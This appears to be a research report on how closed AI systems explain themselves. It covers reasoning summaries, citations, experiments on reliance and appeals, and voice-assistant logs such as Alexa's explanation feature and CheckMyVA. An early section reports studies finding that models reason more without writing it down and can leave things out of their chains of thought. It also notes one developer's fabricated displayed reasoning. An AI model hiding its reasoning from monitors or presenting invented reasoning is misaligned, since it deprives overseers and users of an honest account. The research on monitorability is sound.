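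A reasoning summary adds a step at which information can be lost. A cheaper, less capable model typically writes the summary, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), a security paper whose experiments recovered some of the hidden reasoning. If a chain of thought mentioned a decisive hint 70% of the time, and the summary kept 70% of those mentions, the user would learn of the hint in only 49% of cases.

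The security paper found that Claude's hidden reasoning on programming problems was about five times as long as the summary. This ratio doesn't show whether the summary was accurate, since a summary of that size could keep everything important or drop the one sentence that mattered. In 9 of 18 hidden texts from a Claude Opus model on a mathematics competition, the answer appeared before its derivation. Even the full text wouldn't show whether the derivation was a genuine check or a justification for an answer the model had already reached.

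Some of the reasoning shown to users may be invented rather than summarized from the model's own. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, several developers complained that the summaries often arrived empty, and one estimated that they appeared only a quarter of the time. Another worked around this by having a second language model invent reasoning to display. This is a single anecdote about an older model, but that developer's users could not have told from the screen that the reasoning was fake.

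### Reasoning that models no longer write down

A summary can only condense what the model wrote, and recent models can do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, gave models mathematics problems to solve without written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that allow people to oversee models are weakening, some faster than expected.

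OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces part of the change to ordinary progress. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing their reasoning down, as do models with certain design changes. Later stages of training can make models better at controlling what their chains of thought contain. The UK institute also found that models could leave particular things out of their chains of thought when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

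In Mills (2026), *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that this wasn't intentional. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring models' thoughts to keep getting harder.

None of this shows that models' written reasoning has become less faithful. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out faithfully. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model. They let a model answer more questions without relying on written reasoning, but they don't show how often it does so. The more immediate effect for users is that many questions will produce less reasoning to summarise, and any explanation will have to come after the answer.

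### Citations

Chatbots that search the web often attach links to their answers. A link is a modest explanation, since it shows where a statement supposedly comes from, and the reader can check it without access to the model.

Citation accuracy can mean either the share of citations that support their claims or the share of claims that have a supporting citation. If an answer makes ten claims and links four of them to sources, and three of those sources support the claim, the first figure is 75% and the second is 30%. A chatbot could raise the first figure by citing sources only for its safest claims, so a company that advertises one figure should give the other too.

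Even a link that supports the claim may not be faithful, because a model can write a sentence from what it learned in training and then find a page that agrees. This hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether two medicines are safe together, as long as the page is reliable, but it matters more to someone who wants to know why the chatbot recommended something. A link to a hotel's website can confirm that the hotel has a pool, but not that the pool is why the chatbot ranked it above another hotel. A developer who controls which pages the model can read could remove the hotel's page and ask again, several times if the answers vary. If the recommendation stays the same, the model didn't need that page to make it.

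## Experiments on how explanations change what people do

Whether a link or an explanation helps depends on what people do with it. Researchers typically test this by showing people a mix of right and wrong answers from an AI system, with or without explanations, and comparing their responses. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice. Designers usually want appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is called overreliance.

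For questions with two possible answers, suppose the system is right a share p of the time, and people accept a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones. The share of questions they get right is then

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

An explanation that is merely persuasive might make people ten percentage points more likely to accept the system's answers, whether right or wrong. They would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their accuracy would rise if the system was right more than half the time and fall if it was right less often. An experiment that reports only accuracy can therefore make the same explanation look helpful or harmful, depending on what share of wrong answers the researchers include.

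### What people understand afterwards

Seymour and Such had 1,314 British owners of voice assistants read about a fictional assistant, and analysed 1,290 of the responses. Depending on the version, the assistant worked offline, through its maker's servers, or through both those servers and outside companies. Every text described how the assistant handled a request, and some added details about reliability, privacy, security or a combination of these. The three kinds of assistant and eight kinds of text made 24 versions. Participants then explained the assistant in their own words, as if to a friend.

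In the 400 retellings that the researchers analysed, nearly everyone got at least one thing right and very few people made mistakes. Participants could reread the text, however, which makes this result less impressive. They mostly repeated familiar ideas such as wake words and mishearing. A sixth of participants had read that an outside developer might steal information by giving a skill the same name as a legitimate one, but none of the retellings mentioned this. The explanations may have reminded people of what they already knew more than they taught them anything new.

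Predicting a model's outputs is a harder test of understanding than repeating an explanation. Students who had to make such predictions after seeing an anchor or a LIME explanation could not pass by repeating the text. Asking people whether they feel they understand is easier than either test, but their answers can be badly misleading.

### Agreeing with right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Supporting details, contradictions in those details, and sources seemed to affect whether people accepted an answer. The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 US adults each used a fictional language model called Theta to help answer eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil.

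Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The explanations gave reasons to believe the answer but didn't describe how a model had reached it. The last two columns of the table apply the formula above to the results, first for a model that is right half the time, as Theta was, then for one that is right 90% of the time.

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy if the model is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 90% of the time |
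|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People who saw only Theta's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is probably because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so Theta's wrong answers tended to match people's own hunches.

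Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made people more confident and less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if they saw no explanation, compared with 28% if they saw one. This is a drawback in a closed system, where asking again is one of the few ways a user can catch a mistake.

Sources did more to help people reject wrong answers, even though people opened one only about a quarter of the time. But when Theta gave an explanation as well as sources, agreement with wrong answers rose most of the way back. The sources in this experiment were real and relevant, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites other work in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support.

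With a model that is right half the time, sources alone give the best result. When the model is right 90% of the time, explanations alone beat sources alone, because there are few wrong answers to catch. The two do equally well when the model is right about 75% of the time. This assumes people would treat a better model the same way they treated Theta, which they might not. Still, a company could truthfully report that explanations make its customers more accurate, even though they also make customers more likely to accept each mistake.

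### Showing people the model's reasoning

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how seeing a reasoning model's working affects people. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. They expected participants to recognise the concepts but be unable to solve the problems, and so to rely on the explanation. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

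Each of the five groups had 25 people. The last column shows how often people said the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
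| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", but their figures don't support this for the full reasoning. People who saw it accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. The group that saw no explanation had the largest share of wrong answers among those it accepted, at 47.3%.

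The paper's evidence for showing both sides is stronger, since the group shown both accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point gap between this group and the one given no explanation could easily be due to chance.

People rated the one-sided case for the answer as most helpful and the text that DeepSeek-R1 wrote on the way to its answer as least helpful. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided case afterwards, so it could not have been based on how R1 reached the answer. People's reports of understanding were therefore closer to judgments of plausibility.

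People also accepted more answers when they felt they understood. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the full reasoning helpful, compared with 36% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly (56% compared with 67%). Answers were wrong more often when people found the reasoning unhelpful, so confusion was a useful sign of a possible error.

Some explanations may influence people even when they contain no information about the system. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Manasi Sharma and others in which people rated responses with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones, unless they saw the two together, which users of closed products almost never do.

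### When checking is worth the effort

These effects are not unique to language models. According to Palod and colleagues, Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2021 that explanations made people agree more with AI recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. The hope had been that explanations would help people spot the AI system's mistakes, so that a person and the system together would decide better than either alone.

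*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a reason for these disappointing results. Someone who gets an answer from an AI system can accept it, check the explanation, or do the task themselves. If checking is nearly as much work as the task, many people will just accept the answer. The paper argues that earlier experiments mostly used tasks of this kind. Explanations did reduce overreliance in the paper's own experiments, and by its reasoning they should do so when checking them is much easier than doing the task.

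The contradictions in Kim and colleagues' experiment fit this account. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of around 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was none. But the researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, and there were only three, so something else about those questions could have mattered. The exam problems were much harder to check, since a participant who could check every step of the physics would hardly need the AI.

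Someone refused a loan and told "your file shows a missed payment in March" can check this against a bank statement in a few minutes. If they were told "your payment record lowered your score by 50 points", they would need access to the model to check it. If the argument about effort is right, the first explanation should make mistakes much easier to find, even though the second contains more information about the model.

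Another approach makes people think before they accept an answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contrasts methods that explain the system with methods that get people to weigh the evidence themselves. One of the second kind is cognitive forcing, such as having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that this can reduce overreliance. The extra effort may also drive users away from a product. Tim Miller, who had reviewed how people explain things to each other, has proposed a gentler version in which the system helps people test their own hypotheses.

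Jessica Bo and colleagues tested several ways of changing how people rely on language models. According to Palod and colleagues, the methods reduced overreliance but didn't improve appropriate reliance. Reducing overreliance isn't enough by itself, because a warning that made people doubt everything would also reduce it.

### When people doubt an answer but can't improve on it

People who correctly sense that an answer is wrong may still not make a better decision. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people 40 questions each. For each question, participants read a language model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all old now.

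The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by how often a person gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers, which users normally don't see, scored 75% to 78%. The company that runs a closed model therefore has useful information about when to doubt it, most of which never reaches the user.

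A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short one 34, while the shortest, with about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident, but people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long version (54%) than with the shortest (57%).

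The wording of an answer was more useful. People trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure", so Steyvers and colleagues looked only at the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In those cases, people estimated more accurately how likely an answer was to be right and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, their final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. In 82% of cases, people chose the model's answer anyway. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Learning that B is doubtful doesn't help much if you have no idea whether the answer is A, C or D. The same information would be far more useful to someone who could look the answer up or ask a doctor.

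Trust can also change without a visible change in behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the claims in an AI's answers about research beside the evidence for them. The 26 participants used both this interface and an ordinary one for a writing task. They trusted the language model less with the new interface, by 0.44 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, but their reliance on it and their confidence did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that learning the interface may have left people too little time to edit the text, or that its openness may have made the product as a whole seem more trustworthy even as people grew warier of the model. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest change in behaviour.

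### What makes people trust a system

Seymour and Such's experiment also measured how worried people were about the fictional assistant, on seven-point scales. The table shows the differences in average worry between groups. A positive number means the group named second was more worried.

| Groups compared | Worry that it would fail | Worry that a data breach was likely |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy details → reliability details | +0.81 | +0.66 |
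| Privacy details → security details | +0.66 | +0.61 |
| Basic description → reliability and security details | +0.53 | Not significant |
| Offline → maker's servers | +0.50 | +0.53 |
| Offline → outside companies too | +0.51 | +0.61 |

According to the paper's summary, privacy explanations relieved privacy concerns, while explanations about reliability, which it calls trust explanations, increased trust concerns. The claim about privacy is a little too strong, because people who read privacy details worried less than those who read about reliability or security, but not significantly less than those who read only the basic description. A safer conclusion would be that reliability and security details alarmed people and privacy details didn't.

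That is still surprising, because the privacy text wasn't especially reassuring. It said the provider stored recordings on its servers and used them to improve its speech recognition. Seymour and Such suggest that people may have expected worse, or that the text may have shown that somebody had at least thought about privacy. The reliability text described accidental recordings, wrong orders and a device that stops working without the internet, so it makes sense that it worried people.

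If real customers react the same way, a company has a commercial reason to talk about privacy and keep quiet about failures. But an owner whose request has just gone wrong needs to know about the failures. None of the texts significantly changed how much people trusted the manufacturer to use their data only with consent. People's opinions of manufacturers depended more on which brand of assistant they already owned.

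People's trust in a system also often has little to do with whether the system deserves it. In two experiments on predictive policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) found that no type of explanation affected any measure of appropriate trust, although a hybrid format raised the trust people reported in the first experiment. *Trust Me on This* (2026) showed people pairs of AI answers that differed in quality and found that people's trust didn't always match the quality.

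People affected by a decision may care more about the result than the explanation. The psychologist Christina Pfeuffer co-authored a study in which 929 people took part in an online experiment and judged AI systems that allocated resources. The experiment varied how transparent the system was, across three levels, and whether the outcome was good or bad. Whether the outcome was good was the strongest single predictor of how fair people thought the system was, how much they trusted it and whether they would use it. A lender that surveys mostly successful applicants could therefore mistake their satisfaction with the result for approval of its explanations.

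### Explanations that discourage appeals

In November 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced an experiment in a ResponseSource press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. In the experiment, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had used AI to help decide a case and had ruled against them. Some participants read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

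On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60. People who got an explanation still leaned towards appealing, but less strongly. Intention to appeal was 5.26 with no explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked and 4.33 with an explanation of the recommendation.

The researchers present this as good news for the courts' legitimacy. Whether it is good for the people who lost depends on whether the rulings were right, and the press release doesn't mention any test of that. Fewer appeals would save everyone time and money if the rulings were correct, but would leave more mistakes in place if they were wrong. If an applicant were refused a loan over someone else's missed payment and decided not to complain after a courteous, clear explanation, the explanation would count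 as a success by this experiment's measures.

Researchers could test whether explanations help people decide when to appeal by adapting the method used in reliance studies. Half the participants would get a correct ruling, and half would get one with an error that a careful reader could find, such as a wrong date or another person's record. A good explanation would lower the intention to appeal in the first group and raise it in the second. If it lowered the intention equally in both groups, it would be discouraging appeals without helping people recognize wrong rulings.

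There is some reason to expect the worse result. The Dublin researchers attribute 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to a feeling of being respected. An explanation can make people feel respected even when the ruling is wrong, and perhaps even when the reasons given are poor. An earlier pilot study of automated decisions, *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), suggests the same. Trust in the decision maker correlated strongly with how fair the procedure seemed (0.78). How understandable people found the explanation correlated only weakly with that perceived fairness (0.23), and the result wasn't statistically significant.

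People who lose in court deserve decent treatment, including an explanation, even when the ruling is right. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia) found that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, and that making the AI's decisions easier to interpret narrowed the gap. But a court or lender that measures its explanations by how few people complain will tend to choose the most soothing ones.

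### What a twenty-minute task leaves out

Several of these experiments used artificially unreliable systems. Kim and colleagues and Palod and colleagues both made half the answers wrong, which is a sensible way to collect enough mistakes to study. But someone whose assistant has been right the last 50 times will probably read the next explanation less carefully, if at all. Current models also tend to make fewer errors than GPT-3.5, so the experiments may underestimate how often people accept wrong answers from products they have learned to trust.

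The participants also couldn't do what users normally do. Theta gave one fixed response, and people could write down a follow-up question but never got a reply. Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look up the answers to the trivia questions. These restrictions isolate the effect of the explanation, but they remove ways a suspicious user might correct a mistake. A warning that had no effect in the experiment could still help a user who can look up the answer.

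The low stakes in these experiments are another problem. In the exam experiment, accepting a wrong answer cost a participant 25 cents. The court experiment cost its participants nothing and measured what they said they would do in an imagined dispute. Real appeals involve fees, deadlines and lawyers. People who are angry about losing a home may be harder to placate than people who are imagining it, or they may be too exhausted to appeal even when they intended to.

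Recordings of real conversations avoid some of this artificiality, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that they show what users say next and largely miss what users privately believe and later decide. If someone reads a chatbot's explanation, closes the window and takes the wrong dose of a medicine, the log looks the same as if they had taken the right one.

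## Voice assistants in the home: spoken explanations and readable records

A few research groups have followed households with voice assistants for months or years. Their work covers two ways of explaining a closed assistant. One lets people ask it why it did something, and the other turns the company's records into something the owner can read.

### Asking Alexa why

Amazon (2019) announced two new spoken commands among the privacy features at its product event that September. "Alexa, tell me what you heard" was available that day and makes Alexa read back the latest request, which is enough to reveal a misheard word. "Alexa, why did you do that?" came later and gets a short explanation of what Alexa has just done, which can help when Alexa heard the request correctly but still did the wrong thing.

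When the feature reached Britain in 2020, Pocket-lint gave the example of music that starts unexpectedly. If the owner asks why, Alexa explains that someone in another room is connected over Bluetooth. The owner can check this by walking into the other room. Alexa needs only a record of what started the music to give this explanation.

Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Tell You Why Something Just Happened*, a help page that was still online in May 2026, says the feature covers events including voice requests, Bluetooth connections and routines (automations that the owner sets up, such as turning on the porch light at sunset). People can also ask "What just happened?" or "What's up with that?" As the title suggests, the feature is for recent events, so it would have been little use to the man whose speaker turned on the lights while he was on holiday.

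The help page for "Why did you do that?" doesn't mention Alexa+, so it isn't clear whether the feature still works there. Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History* warns that its spoken commands don't work in Alexa+, so the lack of a similar warning on this page is weak evidence that the feature does. But Alexa+ will give some reply to almost any question, so it matters more whether the reply comes from a stored record, and the owner of the lamp couldn't tell whether it did.

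### What households did with the answers

*Voice Assistants' Accountability through Explanatory Dialogues* (2024) followed 19 households for 19 months to see how Alexa's explanation feature worked in practice. Alexa's explanations were often single replies that took no account of the situation. Over time, people who ran into errors dealt with them in other ways, such as turning the device off, rather than starting a conversation about what had gone wrong. Turning off a malfunctioning speaker is sensible, but the owner learns nothing about the cause and may face the same problem the next day.

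In an earlier, more critical report, *User-friendly Explanatory Dialogues* (2023), Alizadeh, Pins and Stevens drew on a three-year project with 33 German households and concluded that the feature made confusion and frustration worse. These preliminary results came from interviews, fieldwork and design workshops, which can show that an explanation annoyed people, and why. To show that the feature increased confusion overall, they would have needed to compare these households with similar ones that didn't have it.

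Still, even a correct answer could be frustrating. An owner who learns that a phone in another room started the music will want to know whose phone it is, how to disconnect it and whether it will happen again. If Alexa can't answer those questions, the owner can't act on the explanation.

Alizadeh and colleagues therefore argue for explanatory dialogues, which would give people information they can interpret and prompt them to act on current and future problems. The 2024 paper used role-playing workshops to work out what such a dialogue needs, and concluded that it should allow for a range of speech acts, which are things people do by speaking, such as asking, complaining or apologising. It should also take account of the user's feelings and the situation at the time.

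In the Bluetooth example, "Why did you do that?" is more likely a complaint than a question, because the owner's baby has just woken up. A good assistant would stop the music first, then identify the phone and offer to block it. If the owner said the phone was their own, the assistant would have to keep track of the conversation and change its offer.

Mathur and Desai (2026) similarly argue in *Explanations as Dialogues* that timing, tone, persona and the earlier conversation help determine whether an explanation in general works, and that researchers should stop studying explanations as fixed pieces of text. They support this with three scenarios rather than data. One danger is that a company may find it easier to improve an explanation's tone than its content. In the experiment on court rulings, explanations made people less inclined to appeal, and a more considerate Alexa might likewise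 end a complaint without fixing the cause. In 2019, Amazon announced software to detect customers' frustration with Alexa so that Alexa could try to adjust.

Alexa+ should make dialogue easier because, according to Amazon's *Conversations with Alexa+*, it understands the context of a conversation and asks clarifying questions when it doesn't understand a request. In *Interacting with Alexa* (2026), a nine-month case study of one adult with Down syndrome, Alexa couldn't keep track of a conversation over several turns, depended on particular wordings and coped less well with atypical speech. People whom an assistant often misunderstands need explanations most, but the assistant may also misunderstand their requests for them.

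Conversation isn't enough by itself, though. The owner of the lamp asked Alexa+ follow-up questions too, but needed a record to settle the matter.

### CheckMyVA

*Demystification of Technology*, by Pins, Alizadeh and colleagues, describes a tool that puts a voice assistant's records into a form people can use. The researchers developed it with 35 households over three years, starting in 2020. Owners could already look up recent requests in their account settings, but those pages gave no overview of longer periods. The researchers therefore used full copies of the participants' data, which people have a right to request under European data protection law.

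The copies were barely readable. Google supplied a JSON file, a format meant mainly for computer programs, in which a label precedes each piece of information. Every interaction had the same structure, but the labels weren't self-explanatory. Amazon supplied a plain-text table that gave, on one line for each interaction, the time, the command, the name of the audio file and Alexa's reply. Participants who had hoped to learn what the companies knew about them first had to decode the files.

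The researchers also couldn't find a record in Amazon's export of which device had handled each request, although the history page in the owner's account showed it. In a home with several speakers, that is often the first thing an owner would want to know about a strange recording. Amazon's exports took several days to several weeks to arrive, and people had to make a new request each time they wanted newer data.

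The researchers' tool, CheckMyVA, is a free browser extension for Alexa and Google Assistant. Its export guide takes the owner to the right page on the company's website and highlights the steps in red boxes. When the export arrives, the extension unpacks and reads it inside the browser, so the owner doesn't have to upload it to another service. The researchers later made new Alexa interactions appear in the tool in real time, but they couldn't do the same for Google, whose data arrived within minutes or hours.

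The second part is a dashboard, where the owner sorts requests into categories by the words they contain, so requests with "play" or "song" could count as music. A timeline shows each request as a dot in the colour of its category, and the owner can zoom in or hide categories. Colouring the ordinary requests makes the odd ones easier to spot. Other charts show the hours of the week when people make a certain kind of request and how often they use each device.

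Pins, Jakobi and colleagues (2021), in *Alexa, We Need to Talk*, tried out an early version of the timeline with eleven households. Participants were surprised to find activity at night. Some also realised they were looking at what others in the household had said while they themselves were at work.

Participants in the full project mostly found the record reassuring, because it consisted largely of timers, music and other requests that they didn't consider sensitive. That was a reasonable conclusion about the record itself, but an export, like the logs that some owners trusted in the 2018 interviews, can't rule out other recordings. The export also didn't show how far different services exchanged their data, which participants cared about. They asked for a chart of these data flows, but the project ended before the researchers could build one.

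The dashboard could also show events that it couldn't explain. Pins and colleagues show two stored activities that puzzled participants because their purpose was unclear or they happened at unusual times. The dashboard can display only the data that Amazon provides, and Amazon's export, like its history page, doesn't show how Alexa matched a user's words to a command.

### Why people stopped using it

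Only a few participants kept using CheckMyVA regularly on their own initiative. In final interviews, their reasons included curiosity about new recordings, noticing the icon in the browser, looking for funny answers, and finding and deleting insults by other people. Several said the tool might be helpful after an unexpected or incorrect response.

This suggests that most people want to be able to investigate when something goes wrong with their assistant, but don't want to keep watch over it. If so, a separate dashboard is the wrong place for the records. An assistant could instead answer "Why did you do that?" with a short reason and send the relevant entry to the owner's phone, along with the recording. The owner would then have the record when they wanted it, and could use it to check the spoken answer.

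The researchers had planned to include Siri, but they also failed to get usable records from it because Apple pseudonymises the data, separating it from the user's identity. This protects people's privacy but keeps them from reading their own history. Pins and colleagues add that the content of a recording or transcript may still identify someone, so people could lose access to their records without gaining full anonymity.

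The project also tried to show people what a company could infer from their requests, such as the size of the household or a speaker's age and mood. Too few households donated data to train a useful model, so the researchers made mock-ups, including charts of how polite people were, how often they sounded ill and what personality traits they had. The mock-ups may help people imagine a profile, but they aren't evidence that Amazon or Google makes such inferences, or that the inferences would be accurate. Pins and colleagues want companies to disclose how they compile profiles and which criteria they use. They think companies could do this without revealing the algorithms.

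### What a few dozen volunteers can show

Like the interviews, small household studies are better for discovering problems than for measuring how common they are. If one household in ten has a certain problem, a random sample of 19 will include at least one of them about 86% of the time. But if 10 of the 19 households had given up on the feature, the true share among all owners could plausibly be from 30% to 75%.

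The samples also weren't random. Pins and colleagues recruited through digital and social media during the pandemic, and three of the 35 households withdrew. At least 12 of the 32 remaining main participants worked in IT or as research staff. Each main participant managed their household's account, and the project didn't include the partners, children and flatmates whose words were also in the record. Those residents might have been less reassured to learn that one person could read everything they had said to the speaker. The researchers suggest putting the dashboard on a shared tablet, but that would let all residents read each other's requests.

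This bias weakens some findings more than others. Even a group with so many technical people needed help with the raw files, so the average owner is unlikely to do better. People who volunteered for a study of their own data soon stopped looking at it, so most customers probably wouldn't look for long either. But the reassurance may not extend to other people, because those who most fear eavesdropping are less likely to own a speaker or let researchers into their homes.

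The German reports also shouldn't count as independent evidence. The 2023 report on Alexa's explanations and the CheckMyVA chapter share three authors, and both describe a three-year project with about the same number of households, so most of their participants were probably the same.

These studies do, however, follow people over long periods. A researcher who visited after one week might have found people happily asking Alexa why it did things, but the 19-month study could observe them after they had stopped. A case study of a single person can also prove that a failure happens, though, as *Interacting with Alexa* acknowledges, it can't provide statistics about anyone else.

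### Logging where the data go

People who have used a voice assistant for longer don't necessarily know who receives their data. *Enhancing Transparency in AI Voice Assistants* (Liu, Sahu and Chandrahasan, 2025) cites a survey of 237 Alexa users by Major and colleagues, in which 62.4% wrongly believed that Amazon programs everything Alexa says. People with more experience of Alexa were more likely to mistake other companies' skills for Amazon's own.

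In *Why Are Conversational Assistants Still Black Boxes?*, Huynh, Seymour and colleagues (2023) set out to show that an assistant could tell people where their data went. They modified Mycroft, an open-source assistant, to record the provenance of its actions, meaning the people, software, data and events that led to each action.

The system works in five steps:

1. The researchers write templates with blanks for four kinds of information: the command that Mycroft thinks the user gave, the skill's request to an outside service, the skill's response, and any personal data involved.
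2. They add code to Mycroft, and to the skills they want to track, that sends out a message whenever one of the relevant events happens.
3. A separate auditing skill collects these messages and stores the details that belong in the blanks, such as which skill ran and what it sent.
4. When the user asks about the past, the auditing skill fills in the templates and joins them into a network that links each action to its causes.
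5. It searches the network for the answer and puts the result into a sentence.

In the paper's example, a user asks which services received their personal data. The auditing skill looks for all user data in requests that outside services responded to. It then reports the data, in this case the user's location, and the service that received it.

The researchers wrote a sentence template, and the program fills it in from the search results, so the answer is much more likely to be faithful than one a language model makes up from the conversation. It can still be incomplete, because a skill without the extra code doesn't record what it sent. The record of the inferred command could also help with a case like the lamp, since it would show what request, if any, the assistant had detected.

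Huynh and colleagues suggest that an assistant could use the log to detect unusual events. They imagine a garage door that usually opens for two to five minutes at about 8:00 and 18:00 on weekdays, when its owner leaves for work and comes home. If someone asks the assistant to open it in the middle of the night, the owner could get a warning.

An audit log is also a detailed record of life at home, so the researchers would require a recognised voice or a confirmation on a phone before anyone could query it. They also suggest making the log less precise, for example by rounding times to the nearest half-hour. That would reduce what a snooping guest could learn but make some explanations useless. A log that placed both the alleged request and the light at 8:30 PM couldn't show which came first.

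The paper is a proof of concept. The researchers built the log and got an answer from it, but they didn't test whether people understood the answers, wanted them or would keep asking after the first week. Experience with CheckMyVA suggests that many people wouldn't keep asking unless something had gone wrong.

### Is it too difficult for Amazon and Google?

Huynh and colleagues conclude that the lack of transparency in commercial assistants is "fundamentally a business decision rather than a technical limitation". Their conclusion is convincing for some of their proposals.

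The simpler version of their proposal would log what the assistant's maker gives to each skill. The major companies already require skills to request personal data through an official permission system, so they could record which skill received someone's address, when, and which command led to it. A built-in feature could then answer questions from this record. Apple's App Privacy Report does something similar for iPhone apps. The log would miss skills that ask people for personal information in conversation, but the companies' rules forbid this and the researchers say it is rare. It would be hard to believe a company that said it couldn't tell customers which skills had received their address.

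Tracking data after a skill receives it is harder. If a company can see an app's code, as Google can with some apps for its assistant, software could scan the code when the developer submits it and find every place where the app sends user data elsewhere. Alexa skills run outside Amazon's platform and Amazon can't see their code, so developers would have to log their data sharing voluntarily. Those with something to hide would be the least likely to do so.

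The researchers reply that Amazon chose to design its platform this way. That is true, but reversing the choice would be a much bigger job than adding a log. By Amazon's count, Alexa already had more than 100,000 skills in 2019, and people used it billions of times a week. Mycroft was an easier case because it doesn't separate the assistant from its skills the way the large platforms do. Huynh and colleagues themselves call complete audit trails "a considerable technical and business challenge". Their prototype is good evidence that such explanations are possible, but it can't show what it would take to provide them at Amazon's scale.

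The prototype also predates Alexa+. A similar log could list every service a language model contacted and the data it sent to each, but not the model's reasons.

### Controls in 2026

In March 2025, Amazon removed an option that let people stop their voice recordings from being sent to its servers. SlashGear's *Amazon's New Policy Change Might Make You Throw Out Your Alexa Device* links the change to preparations for Alexa+. In a statement quoted in the article, Amazon said it was focusing on the controls that customers use most and that work well with generative AI, which relies on Amazon's cloud.

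Customers can still tell Amazon not to save their recordings, but this is weaker protection than keeping the recordings in the house, because everyone now has to trust Amazon to delete them.

The need for cloud computing is a plausible reason to leave the option out of Alexa+, but it doesn't justify removing the option from the original Alexa, which already had it. Low use doesn't justify the removal either. Few people used CheckMyVA regularly, but several expected to want it when something went wrong. A privacy control may likewise matter a great deal to the few people who turn it on.

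Amazon's history page now does some of what CheckMyVA did. Owners can filter the entries by date, device or profile, listen to them and delete them, according to Amazon's *Review Your Alexa History*. If people choose not to save recordings, Amazon still keeps transcripts for a while to help them review their conversations, according to *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings and Transcripts Automatically*. Amazon therefore treats readable records as a reason to keep more data, although these people might prefer to have no history at all.

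With the original Alexa, people could delete recordings by saying "Delete what I just said." Alexa+ is much better at conversation, but its owners have to delete recordings in the app or on the website. In May 2026, some owners still had the spoken commands because Amazon offered Alexa+ only in English and left incompatible devices on the original Alexa.

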